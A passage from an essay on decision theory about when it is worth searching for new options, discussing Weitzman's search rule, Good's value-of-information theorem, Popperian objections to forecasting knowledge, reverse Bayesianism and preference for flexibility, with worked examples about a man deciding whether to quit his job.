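| Weeks available | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
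| 1 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 72.8 |
| No limit | 73.3 |

With a 0.3 chance each week, he will need 3.33 weeks on average. That will cost him 6.67, which gives the last figure, 80 − 6.67 = 73.3.

This is also his reservation value, the value of his best option at which the expected gain from another week's search equals its cost. If his best option were worth 74, another week would bring an expected gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, less than the cost of 2, so he should stop. If it were worth 73, the expected gain would be 2.1 and he should keep looking.

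Quitting is worth 55 to him, well below 73.3, so as long as the numbers stay the same he should never quit, even after ten fruitless weeks. But if his chance each week is really 0.3, ten failures in a row have a probability of only about 3%, and by then he would surely have begun to doubt that figure. The calculation treats the weeks as independent, which assumes that he learns nothing from failure. If each failure lowers his credence that a better option is within reach, he should stop once his chance for the coming week drops below 0.08.

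### Weitzman's search rule

The friend's case is a simple instance of a problem that economists have solved in a much more general form. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes Pandora facing several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. She knows what it costs to open each box, how long she will wait to learn its contents, and how likely each possible reward is. She opens one box at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

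Working out her best plan by brute force would mean considering every set of boxes that might still be closed, together with every reward she might have in hand. Weitzman proved that she can do without this. She gives each box a reservation price, which is his name for the reservation value. If we leave out the waiting time, it is the number z that satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is the reward inside. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when the best reward she has found is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed. Each price depends only on the box it belongs to, so she can work them out one by one.

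When a box contains either a reward R, with probability p, or nothing, the equation becomes z = R − c/p. For the friend, z = 80 − 2/0.3, which again gives 73.3.

The box Pandora should open first is not always the one she should choose if she could open only one. Weitzman's example is a research department that could develop either of two technologies to make production cheaper. Alpha would save 100 or 55, with equal chances. It costs 15 to develop and takes one period. Omega would save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. It costs 20 and takes two periods, and the interest rate is 10% a period. If the department could develop only one of them, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 against 19.7 for omega. But if it can develop one and then decide about the other, it should start with omega, which is worth 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

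The department should try omega first because omega's big prize would end the search and save the cost of alpha. If it starts with alpha and gets only 55, it will want to try omega anyway. A box's worst outcomes don't affect when Pandora should open it, because she doesn't have to keep a bad result. Someone looking for options may therefore do well to start with an idea that is unlikely to work but would end the search if it did, such as moving to a different profession, and leave the safe and modest ideas for later.

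Weitzman acknowledged how much his result depends on his assumptions. Pandora must learn nothing about the other boxes from opening one. She can't open two at once, give up on a box halfway through, or collect part of a reward while still searching. She can always go back to an earlier find. If she may open only some of the boxes, following the rule can lead her to open the wrong ones, as it would in the department's case if there were money for only one project.

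Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices remain the right guide for a large class of ways a searcher might learn about the alternatives while searching. Weitzman also required Pandora to open a box before taking its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that the order in which to open boxes and the point at which to stop can both change. Her version is often more realistic, since the friend could accept a new job without first finding out everything about it.

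For the dispute between Masrani and Mauricio, the most important assumption is that Pandora knows how many boxes there are and what each might contain, though not what is actually inside. Weitzman lists "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things the model leaves out. His applications are a worker with several firms to approach, a shopper with several stores to visit and a company with several technologies to develop. In each case the searcher finds out how good a known option is. The friend hadn't thought of part-time work, so he had no such box to open. The calculation in his case avoids this problem by treating the whole week's thought as the box.

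*Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets* (Pavan and Fershtman 2020) comes closer to what Mauricio needs. Its decision-maker starts with a few alternatives and at each point can either examine one of them further or search for new ones. An online shopper, for example, can click on a product on the first page of results or go to the second page. Pavan and Fershtman prove that searching for new alternatives has a reservation price too, and that the best policy is always to take the action with the highest reservation price. The decision-maker can therefore compare "look for more options" with the existing options by the same measure, as in the inclusion argument.

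One of their results matches the friend's table of weeks. If the prospects of search stay the same or improve, someone who once finds search worthwhile will never go back to the alternatives they already had. If the prospects get worse, they may put those alternatives aside for a while and return to them later. The second case is probably more common when people are thinking up options, since the obvious ideas tend to come first.

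The model proves what Mauricio had only suggested. But it applies only to a person who has beliefs about how likely a search is to turn up various kinds of alternatives. It also treats discovery as a draw from a lottery, though the odds can depend on the results of earlier draws. If the friend uses a criticism to work out what a better arrangement would have to be like, the model can represent this only as a rise in the odds of finding one.

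### Free information and Good's theorem

A famous theorem supports Mauricio's claim that there is often high expected utility in learning more. The theorem solves an older problem. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells his example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. We might work out the chance that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and many other relevant facts. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. If they are right, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, and it is hard to see why the second is better.

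In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that if information costs nothing, a person who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by getting it before choosing, and can expect to do better if some possible result would change their choice. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, Savage included a version in his 1954 book, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

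The friend's original table can illustrate the proof. Suppose he knows a recruiter who will tell him for free whether better work is available, and who is right 80% of the time. The next table splits the expected utility of each option by whether the recruiter says yes or no. For quitting, the "yes" part is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 41.

| | Recruiter says yes | Recruiter says no | Total |
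|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Stay | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The better option for each answer | 41 | 25 | 66 |

If he chooses before asking, he has to take one of the first two rows as a whole, and the better total is 55. If he asks first, he can pick the larger number in each column, which gives him 66. Picking the largest number in each column can never give a smaller total than picking the best single row. In symbols, where f(j, k) is the entry for option j and answer k,

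Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal if the same option is best whatever the answer, as it would be if the recruiter were only guessing.

Good's proof requires people to update their credences by Bayes' rule on something they learn for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to people who are unsure what they have observed. A more serious restriction is that looking must not change anything the results depend on. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion clearly false as a general claim and describes a case like Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what the chooser will do and arranged the prizes accordingly. In a milder, everyday case, if the friend asks his manager whether he could go part-time, the manager learns that he is unhappy, and staying may no longer be worth 50.

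The theorem is about information and doesn't directly cover new options. The recruiter changed the friend's credences, but the friend's table still had the same two rows. A similar point holds for new options, because adding one can't lower the highest expected utility in the table when he can ignore it. So if thinking took no time or effort and had no side effects, a maximiser would never have a reason to refuse it.

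Critics could say that Good had explained why people should collect new evidence, but not why they should use all the evidence they already have. Good replied that what a person already knows is like a written record, and that consulting the record is an observation too. If consulting it does not itself reduce utility, the theorem applies to it too. Mauricio's argument is similar because it counts thinking as one of the things a person can choose to do.

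David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick and one of Popper's main defenders, criticised Good's answer in a chapter of his 1994 book *Critical Rationalism* called "On the Maximization of Expected Futility". For a Popperian, a rise in expected utility is no achievement in itself, because the person calculates both figures from the credences they had before they looked. The friend's 66 depends on his belief that the recruiter is right 80% of the time. If she is in fact right only 40% of the time, people in his position who follow her advice will average 48, and they would have done better to quit without asking. The theorem is still true, so he should expect to benefit from asking, but whether he does depends on whether he is right about her.

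A Bayesian can accept all of this. Nobody can decide using credences they don't have, and Good was explaining why it is reasonable to prefer more evidence, which doesn't require a guarantee that the evidence will help. But the objection does mean that a defender of MEU can't use the theorem as independent proof that the method works, because the theorem's conclusion is stated in terms of expected utility.

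Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, gives a different explanation of why people investigate before they choose, which is that they would rather find their mistakes before it is too late. He compares this to having a medical examination because one wants to be well. This is a good reason to ask the recruiter, but it doesn't help the friend decide how much to pay her. Miller concedes that Popper's theory, unlike Bayesianism, has no extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk. Critical rationalists have little to offer in place of the expected-utility formula for deciding when a search is worthwhile.

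### Whether "think of something better" is an option

The inclusion argument starts from the claim that people can put option generation on their list of options. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, remarks that brokering world peace would be great, but that nobody ought to choose it if it isn't an option for them. "Think of something better" looks similar, because the friend can't have a good idea just by deciding to have one.

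Savage's theory includes many acts that nobody could perform. The main alternative, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, ranks propositions of every kind, whether or not anyone can make them true. Mullen points out that neither theory does much to identify which of these acts or propositions are options. Decision theory needs a further account to do that.

Brian Hedden proposed one in 2012. He argued that a person's options are the decisions they can make at the time. To see why he chose decisions rather than actions, suppose the friend thinks he could switch to a four-day week, but his employer would refuse. If "work four days a week" were one of his options, it might have the highest expected utility, and the theory would require him to do something he can't do. He can, however, decide to ask for four days, and that decision can be right even if the answer is no.

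Mullen reaches a similar view. An option has to be something the person really can do, and it also has to be available from their own point of view, but something can meet one condition without meeting the other. Mullen resolves this conflict in favour of the person's point of view, so that in a typical case your options are the decisions you are certain you can make. For people who doubt their ability to decide, he has a more complicated account, on which options are conditional statements. He distinguishes decisions from attempts and outward actions with an example in which Mary secretly straps down Benny's arm and then asks him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it and tries, and his muscles tighten, but his arm doesn't move.

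Someone trying to think of a better option may be in Benny's position. They can decide to think of one, try hard all week and still come up with nothing. So on either account, "decide to spend the week trying" is an option but "think of something better" isn't. This doesn't weaken the inclusion argument, because the friend's calculation already included a 0.7 chance of failure, and Mauricio only has to replace "generate" with "try to generate".

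Part-time work is more of a problem. Until the friend thinks of it, he can't be certain that he can decide to ask for it, at least if certainty requires having the idea in mind. On Mullen's account it then isn't one of his options, so he can quit without considering it and still maximise expected utility. A defender of MEU can blame him only for failing to look. But the same reasoning applies to looking. If it never occurs to him that he could spend a week finding alternatives, that isn't one of his options either, and he hasn't failed to maximise. Mauricio's concession therefore weakens his case more than he allowed. People who forget to look because they are busy comparing the options in front of them aren't breaking the rule, so their bad decisions are no argument for following it.

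Mauricio could loosen the requirement so that an option counts if the person would be certain of being able to choose it as soon as someone mentioned it. The friend would agree that he could spend a week thinking, but he would also agree that he could ask for part-time work. Asking for part-time work would then have been an option all along, probably the best one, and he should have chosen it at once instead of giving up 2 for a week's thought. On this reading, people would have much less reason to generate options, since many of the things they might think of would already count as options.

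The inclusion argument therefore works only if looking for options counts as an option before anyone has thought of it, while part-time work doesn't, or if people already have looking in mind. The second condition is easier to defend. Part-time work is an answer to one person's problem, whereas looking for alternatives is possible in nearly every decision, so people can make a habit of considering it. Mullen counts the choice between deciding now and deciding later among the ordinary choices that decision theory covers, and someone who is about to resign usually knows that he could do it next month instead. But he may still need a friend to suggest using that month to look for alternatives.

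## Can an option nobody has thought of be given a value?

The calculation in favour of a week's thought used a 0.3 chance of finding a better option and a value of 80 for whatever the friend found. Both figures still need a source. A defender of MEU needs figures like these to compare looking for options with choosing one now. Popper's followers doubt that anyone can have them, because an option nobody has thought of is future knowledge.

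### Popper on predicting knowledge

Popper summed up his argument in five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Masrani quotes them in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, the last essay in his series:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
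3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes forecasts in the way that physics does.
5. "Historicism", Popper's name for the attempt to find such a theory, is therefore misconceived.

Popper called the second step decisive. If someone could say today exactly what a scientist will discover next year, they would have made the discovery already. He also had a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can finish working out its own future results before they arrive. He credited Alan Turing with the technique behind the proof.

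He applied the conclusion to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and he accepted that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

Masrani used the argument against probabilities as well as definite predictions. Mauricio objected that this didn't follow, since people who can't say what will happen may still be able to say how likely it is. Masrani admitted that he had explained the step badly, and narrowed his claim with an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. Last week a lift's cable looked frayed, so there was a risk that the lift would fall. Someone has since inspected the cable and found it sound, so the risk has dropped to zero. New knowledge can overturn any estimate of risk in this way, but some events, such as the return of Halley's comet, will happen whether or not people learn more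 about them. Masrani therefore rules out probabilistic forecasts only for events that depend on future knowledge. One of his examples is Thomas Malthus's forecast of mass starvation, which took no account of what people would learn about growing food.

The lift is a poor example for his purpose. Before the inspection, the chance that the cable would break was a good reason to take the stairs. Everyone agrees that credences change when people learn something, but a credence can still be useful until then.

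Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a broader objection. He allowed that Popper might be right in some technical sense of "predict", but pointed out that people have to plan for social and technological change anyway. He thought forecasting advanced AI was harder than forecasting the climate, but not a different kind of task. Masrani replied that it was a different kind of task, because climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while forecasts of technology extend trends, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at the age of one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate the two cases cleanly, because the climate in 2100 also depends on what people burn, which depends in turn on what they invent. Climate scientists deal with this by making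 separate forecasts for different levels of emissions. Popper limited his argument in a way that allows such forecasts.

When applied to options, Popper's second step rules out less than Masrani needs. Nobody can describe a new idea before having it, but people can sometimes predict that they or others will have one. An engineer may confidently expect next year's computer chips to use less power than this year's without knowing how the designers will manage it. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani himself argues against Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper, that we can predict human behaviour. Whether someone who spends a week thinking will come up with a new idea is partly a question about human behaviour.

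### Kirzner on search and discovery

In a 1997 survey of his work on entrepreneurs, the economist Israel Kirzner distinguished searching for information that one knows one lacks from discovering something that one didn't know one lacked. A person who wants a plumber's phone number knows what is missing and roughly how long it will take to look up, so they can judge whether the search is worth the trouble. Someone who has walked past a cheaper grocer's every day for years without noticing it isn't searching for anything. When they finally notice the shop, they are surprised to have overlooked it, and Kirzner treats this surprise as the mark of discovery.

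Kirzner used the idea to explain profit. If a product sells for less in one part of a town than in another, the first person to notice can make money, and the opportunity exists only because nobody else has noticed. He called the ability to notice such opportunities alertness. He did not think people could decide how much alertness to use the way they decide how much information to buy, because they would already have to know what they were overlooking.

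Weitzman's boxes are clearly a case of search, but thinking up options is harder to classify. The friend who wanted to quit his job knew he lacked a good option, so he had a reason to look for one, but he couldn't have said what he was looking for. Someone who is content with their options doesn't have that reason. On Kirzner's account, such a person can't list "notice what I have overlooked" as something to do, and can't use MEU to decide how much effort to put into it.

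People can still choose habits that make surprises more likely, such as walking home by a different route or having lunch with people in other trades. They could judge whether such a habit is worthwhile by how often it has led to something useful before, without knowing what they will notice next.

### Using a track record

This is the main reply to Popper's argument, and it works well when the record is long. Suppose an architect has kept notes on her last 40 commissions. Each time, after reaching an acceptable design, she spent another week sketching. In 12 cases the extra week led to a design for which the client paid an average of £8,000 more. The expected gain from another week's sketching is therefore 0.3 × £8,000 = £2,400, and a week of her time costs £1,500, so she should spend the extra week on her next commission too, even though she has no idea what she will draw.

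Masrani's standard allows this calculation. He objects to probabilities that no data constrain, but 12 out of 40 is a count. He might answer that the count describes the architect and not the future. He says something similar about Scott Alexander, who made 37 predictions for 2019 with 80% confidence and got 31 right. Masrani thinks this record shows how far to trust Alexander's feelings of confidence, and that a few hundred pub quiz questions would have shown the same thing. But the architect needs a fact about herself, because she is deciding whether to rely on her own sketching.

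Her record is still only a trend, and when she relies on it, she is guessing that nothing important has changed. She may be running out of ideas, or her next client may want something she has never built. A critical rationalist would tell her to look for reasons like these, which is good advice, but it doesn't give her a reason to ignore the record.

She also can't learn much about rare ideas from forty commissions. If one extra week in 500 would produce a design that made her famous, she has probably not had that week yet, so her average doesn't include it. When a search is worthwhile mainly because of a small chance of an enormous success, even a fairly long record may be a poor guide to the search's value.

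Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. A naturalist who has caught some number of butterflies wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species nobody has seen. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, applies the same mathematics to a researcher or funding agency that wants to know whether the next idea will be new. If someone has had T ideas so far, and N of them were different from all the earlier ones, then

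chance that the next idea is new = (α × N + θ) ÷ (T + θ)

The number θ measures how strongly the person expected new ideas at the start. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much each new idea raises their expectation of more. Schipper explains the rule with an imaginary urn that starts with only a black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball represents having a new idea. The person then puts it back, adds α to its weight and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Drawing a coloured ball represents an old idea coming up again, and the person returns it with another of the same colour.

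The next table applies the formula to three invented records. The first pair of values for α and θ gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838.

| Record so far | α = 0, θ = 1 | α = 0.5, θ = 1 | α = 0, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 idea | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 20 ideas, 8 of them different | 5% | 24% | 33% |
| 1,000 ideas, 50 of them different | 0.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

People who started with very different expectations all agree after 1,000 ideas that the next idea will probably be an old one. They don't agree on much after only one idea, because their estimates then depend almost entirely on α and θ. Schipper shows how to work out these two numbers from a person's choices between bets. This shows what the person believes, but not whether they are right to believe it.

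I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, published a method in 1953 that needs neither number. He credited the idea to Turing, whose work Popper had also drawn on for the opposite purpose. The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new species as the share of past observations that belong to species seen exactly once. If 5 of someone's 20 ideas have come up only once, the chance that the next is new is about 25%. The method gives no answer when there are no ideas on record.

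Both methods assume that the order of past observations doesn't matter. This is reasonable for butterflies if the naturalist keeps using the same net in the same wood. It is less reasonable for a person working on one problem, who usually thinks of the easy answers first and then uses what was wrong with them to find others. The methods also estimate only the chance that an idea will be new, not how good it will be, and most new ideas are bad. The architect's notes were more useful because they included how much her clients paid.

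The reply is much weaker where there is no record. In 2020 Ord gave roughly a one in two chance that AI systems able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within a century, starting from the overall view of experts in the field. Masrani imagines another expert who puts the chance at 0.00001%, and argues that we learn nothing from either number because people can make up any number and defend it in the same way. He exaggerates, since the experts may have reasons for their numbers. But nobody can check those numbers against a count of earlier inventions of this kind.

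People sometimes try to account for possibilities nobody has thought of by adding up the probabilities of the ones they have thought of and giving the remainder to "something else". The physician astupple, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this doesn't work. He accepts forecasts that carry the caveat "unless we figure out something else", but thinks nobody can give that caveat a meaningful probability. He is right that subtraction can't provide one, because the listed possibilities add up to 90% only if the person has already decided to leave 10% for the rest.

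The second half of his claim is too strong, because a person can sometimes use the record of similar cases. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem at work may know how often colleagues with unfamiliar problems found a way around them. But several groups of cases may seem similar and have different success rates. If all the rates are high enough to make looking for a new option worthwhile, the person should look, whichever group is right. If only some are, the expected-utility calculation depends on a guess about which group to use.

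### Beliefs after a surprise

Economists have developed formal theories of awareness growth, their term for people conceiving of something new. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only moves credence between possibilities the person has already thought of.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for these cases. When a person gives some credence to a new possibility, they reduce their credence in each old one by the same proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. For example, the tired man had a credence of 0.6 that the cause was his work and 0.4 that it was his manager. He then thinks of his commute and gives it a credence of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the other two. His credence in his work becomes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and in his manager 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so he still considers his work one and a half times as likely as his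 manager to be the cause.

On this account, awareness growth is Bayesian updating in reverse, which is where the name comes from. Suppose he works from home for a month, feels no better, and rules out the commute. By Bayes' rule he divides the other two credences by 0.75, which brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4, their values before he thought of the commute.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. The main one is that discovering a new outcome shouldn't change how a person ranks two gambles that differ only in the old states. If the man would rather bet on his work than on his manager, with both bets cancelled if it turns out to be neither, then thinking of his commute gives him no reason to switch. A second condition is that his attitude to known risks stays the same.

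Karni and Vierø build the list of states out of acts and outcomes so that they can handle different kinds of discovery. A state specifies which outcome each act would lead to, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and the agent has to shift some credence from the four old states to the five new ones. Their example is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or drown, but not that he might find a continent.

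A new act has a different effect. With three acts and two outcomes there are eight states, because each of the four old states splits in two, according to whether the new act would turn out well or badly in it. Suppose a doctor has two treatments and a credence of 0.3 that the first would work and the second would not. When somebody invents a third treatment, that 0.3 is split between the case in which the third would work and the case in which it wouldn't. The two parts must add up to 0.3, but the rule puts no other limit on them.

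The rule is therefore least helpful with new options, which are what critical rationalists care about most. The doctor keeps all her old credences and has to decide from scratch how good the new treatment is. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of newly discovered events, but they answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's first credences either, and people use it anyway. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to know how to revise beliefs, but a person deciding whether to look for options needs the probability before the discovery. In the 2013 model, people act as if they were certain that no discoveries lay ahead, however many they have already made, so they would see no point in paying to look for something new.

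### Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism

Some philosophers think the rule is wrong even for beliefs after a discovery. Anna Mahtani, of the London School of Economics, published a counterexample in 2021. In it, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in a flat that he shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also think the singer is equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant.

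If you give the second tenant a credence of 0.2 and keep the old ratio between Bob and the landlord, each of them gets 0.4. Your credence that the singer is a tenant is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, while your credence that it is the landlord is only 0.4, although the two used to be equal. To keep those equal as well, you would have to give the landlord the same credence as Bob and the same credence as "Bob or the second tenant". That is possible only if the second tenant gets zero, so you could never take the new possibility seriously.

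An obvious repair is to apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, Bob and the landlord, and let the credence in "a tenant" change as needed. Mahtani gives a counterexample. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side of such coins always shows the same picture. Then you learn that some of them have a different picture. Heads and tails should clearly stay at 0.5 each, so the familiar picture must lose credence to the new one while heads loses none. In this case, the more general possibilities keep their ratio, rather than the most specific ones.

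Her main target was a general version of the rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley had defended. Karni and Vierø can answer that the second tenant adds a possibility while the new picture splits an existing one, and that they treat these two kinds of growth separately. The answer works, but a person has to decide which kind of growth has occurred before applying the rule, and that is most of the difficulty.

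Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object instead that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. The party would explain the secrecy equally well, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to their being just good friends. Under the rule, the ratio of those two probabilities should not change.

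One way to defend the rule is to divide such a change into two stages. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), by the economist Evan Piermont, a person first extends their beliefs to the new possibilities, keeping the old ratios, and then updates on ordinary evidence that came with those possibilities. Their final beliefs may therefore not have the old ratios. This makes good sense if the suggestion about the party came from someone who might know, but it is less convincing if you thought of the party yourself while walking home, since you then received no new evidence and only saw the old evidence differently.

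It can also matter who raises a new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers people who may have their own reasons for making someone else aware of something. Suppose a builder tells a client that the ground might hide old foundations, which would make the job expensive. The client hadn't thought of this, but she should also ask which kinds of builder would gain by mentioning it. If she only scales down her old credences, she may still give some credence to kinds of builder who would have stayed quiet. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities she can't rule out after considering the builder's motives. It also requires her to give some credence to at least some of the new possibilities, so she can't dismiss them all as a sales tactic.

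These objections limit the rule to cases in which a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. This is true of many new options. For example, learning of a third treatment is usually no reason to change one's mind about the first two. But criticism often leads to a new option by showing that something was wrong with the old ones, and then the old credences should change.

### Expecting to be surprised

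People who have often been surprised can expect to be surprised again. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, regard it as the central puzzle about awareness that a person can never predict what they will become aware of, yet can learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something. In their example, a conservationist in Australia wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or carry on pulling it up by hand. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might attack native plants, or that she could use a chemical instead. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it eradicated the cactus, but some other introduced species did a lot of harm. A conservationist who knows that history can suspect that her decision table is incomplete, even if she can't say what is missing.

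Steele and Stefánsson accept that awareness growth can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably. But they argue that anticipating awareness growth has much more regular effects, and that the standard Bayesian theory needs only modest changes to represent them.

Karni and Vierø made one such change to their own model in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, final version 2017). They add an outcome called "none of the above", which stands for everything the person can't yet describe. The person has a credence that an act will lead to this outcome, and also a utility for it, which is high if they find the unknown exciting and low if they fear it.

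Their example is a choice between two medicines. Doctors have used one for years and know its effects. The other has done better in trials, but it is new and might have side effects that nobody has imagined. The numbers in the next table are invented, and u stands for the utility of the unknown.

| Medicine | Works (worth 100) | Fails (worth 0) | None of the above (worth u) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
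| Old | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 70 |
| New | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 + 0.1 × u |

The new medicine is better if u is above −100. A patient should therefore take the old one only if they think the value of an unforeseen effect would, on average, be at least as far below that of failure as the value of success is above it. The 2013 model has no last column, so the patient would compare only the known results.

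A patient's choices can reveal that they are taking the last column into account. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine working than on the old one, but takes the old one when ill. If working and failing were the only possible results, this would make no sense. Karni and Vierø take it as a sign that the patient expects a result they can't describe and is afraid of it.

The model also allows a person's credence in "none of the above" to rise, fall or stay the same after a discovery, and the person has to judge which is right. When explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, fewer regions were left to find, so people could reasonably expect fewer surprises. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but also opened up new areas of biology and made people realise how much more they didn't know.

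Other economists have represented the unknown differently. As Karni and Vierø describe it, a theory by Simon Grant and John Quiggin includes two kinds of surprise, one better and one worse than every known outcome, and the person can't say how likely either is. In a theory by Asen Kochov, people who know that their picture of the world is incomplete have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Critical rationalists may find these theories easier to accept, since neither requires an exact number for something that nobody can describe. But a range of credences produces a range of expected utilities, and the ranges for "look" and "choose now" can overlap.

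The 2017 model can assign a value to an act that might have unforeseen results, so it comes closer than reverse Bayesianism to valuing the search for options. But Karni and Vierø deal only with the anticipation of new outcomes, and leave the anticipation of new acts to future work. The difference matters because a patient who takes a medicine has to live with its side effects, whereas someone who thinks of a bad option can ignore it. Fear of the unknown may be a good reason to avoid an untested medicine, but it is a poor reason not to spend an hour thinking up alternatives.

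### The value of keeping options open

Another group of theories is about the freedom to ignore bad options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now, often called a menu, and pick something from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they think any menu is at least as good as every smaller menu contained in it. They may also think that two menus combined are better than either alone. Someone who knew exactly what they would want later would never think this, because one of the two menus would already contain the item they were going to pick.

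We can write the value of a menu M as

V(M) = Σₛ p(s) × maxₓ u(x, s)

where each s is a way the person's preferences might turn out, p(s) is its probability, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. In each case the person will pick whatever they then like best, so only the best item counts.

Suppose a traveller can buy a ticket for the morning train, a ticket for the evening train, or a flexible ticket for either. She thinks it equally likely that she will want to leave early or late. (These figures are also invented.)

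| Ticket | If she wants to leave early | If she wants to leave late | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Evening only | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Flexible | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The flexible ticket is worth 3 more to her than the evening one, and she doesn't have to know what might make her want to leave early. Kreps later suggested reading the theory as an account of unforeseen contingencies, in which people keep their options open because they expect something to come up but can't say what. The theorist infers a person's possible future preferences from their choices between menus, so nobody has to list the events that would cause those preferences.

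Kreps's original theory doesn't determine these future preferences uniquely. If we halve the probability of one of them and double its utilities, for example, every menu keeps its value. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved part of the problem by letting menus include lotteries. A person's choices then reveal an essentially unique set of possible future preferences, and the size of the set measures how uncertain the person is about what may come up. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant that doesn't serve cake.

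These theories give a value to having options and explain why someone might pay for options without being able to say what they are for. But every item on a menu has to be something the person can already name. The traveller may not foresee why she will want the evening train, but she knows it exists. If a colleague with a car would have given her a lift but she never thought of asking, the lift isn't on any of her menus, and we can't infer from her choice of ticket what it would have been worth.

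Adding an unknown item X to a menu that already contains the best known option raises the menu's value by the same expected gain that appears in the formula for a week's thought. Neither formula gives the chance that X will be good, so we have to estimate it from a track record or guess. None of these theories, including reverse Bayesianism and the model with "none of the above", explains how a person comes to think of X.

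People can put a price on an option they can't describe. Someone who pays £200 to extend a deadline by a week, when they expect no news and have no other use for the time, is paying for whatever they may think of. They won't know until the week is over whether they paid too much.

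## When to stop looking for options

A person who spends another week thinking has judged that the week is worthwhile, and that judgement took some thinking too. The man deciding whether to quit his job worked out that a week's thought would leave him 5.5 better off than quitting at once, based on a guess that he had a 0.3 chance of finding an option worth 80. He could have tried to improve the guess first, but then he would have had to decide whether improving it was worth the trouble, and so on. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that in daily life people stop at some finite point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

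Suppose the friend has only one week available and thinks his chance is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.05, an average of 0.3. A careers adviser could tell him which it is. If it is 0.55, using the week gives him a net gain of 11.75. If it is 0.05, using the week gives him a net loss, so he would skip it and gain nothing. Seeing the adviser therefore raises his expected gain from 5.5 to 5.875, and he should give up no more than 0.375 for the meeting. But the 0.55, the 0.05 and the equal odds are also guesses, and he could spend time examining those too.

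The stakes shrink as he goes on, because he is now deciding about a meeting rather than his career. This is a good practical reason to stop early, but it doesn't settle the question in general, because someone who has badly misjudged the original numbers may also misjudge how much checking them would help.

### Masrani's regress

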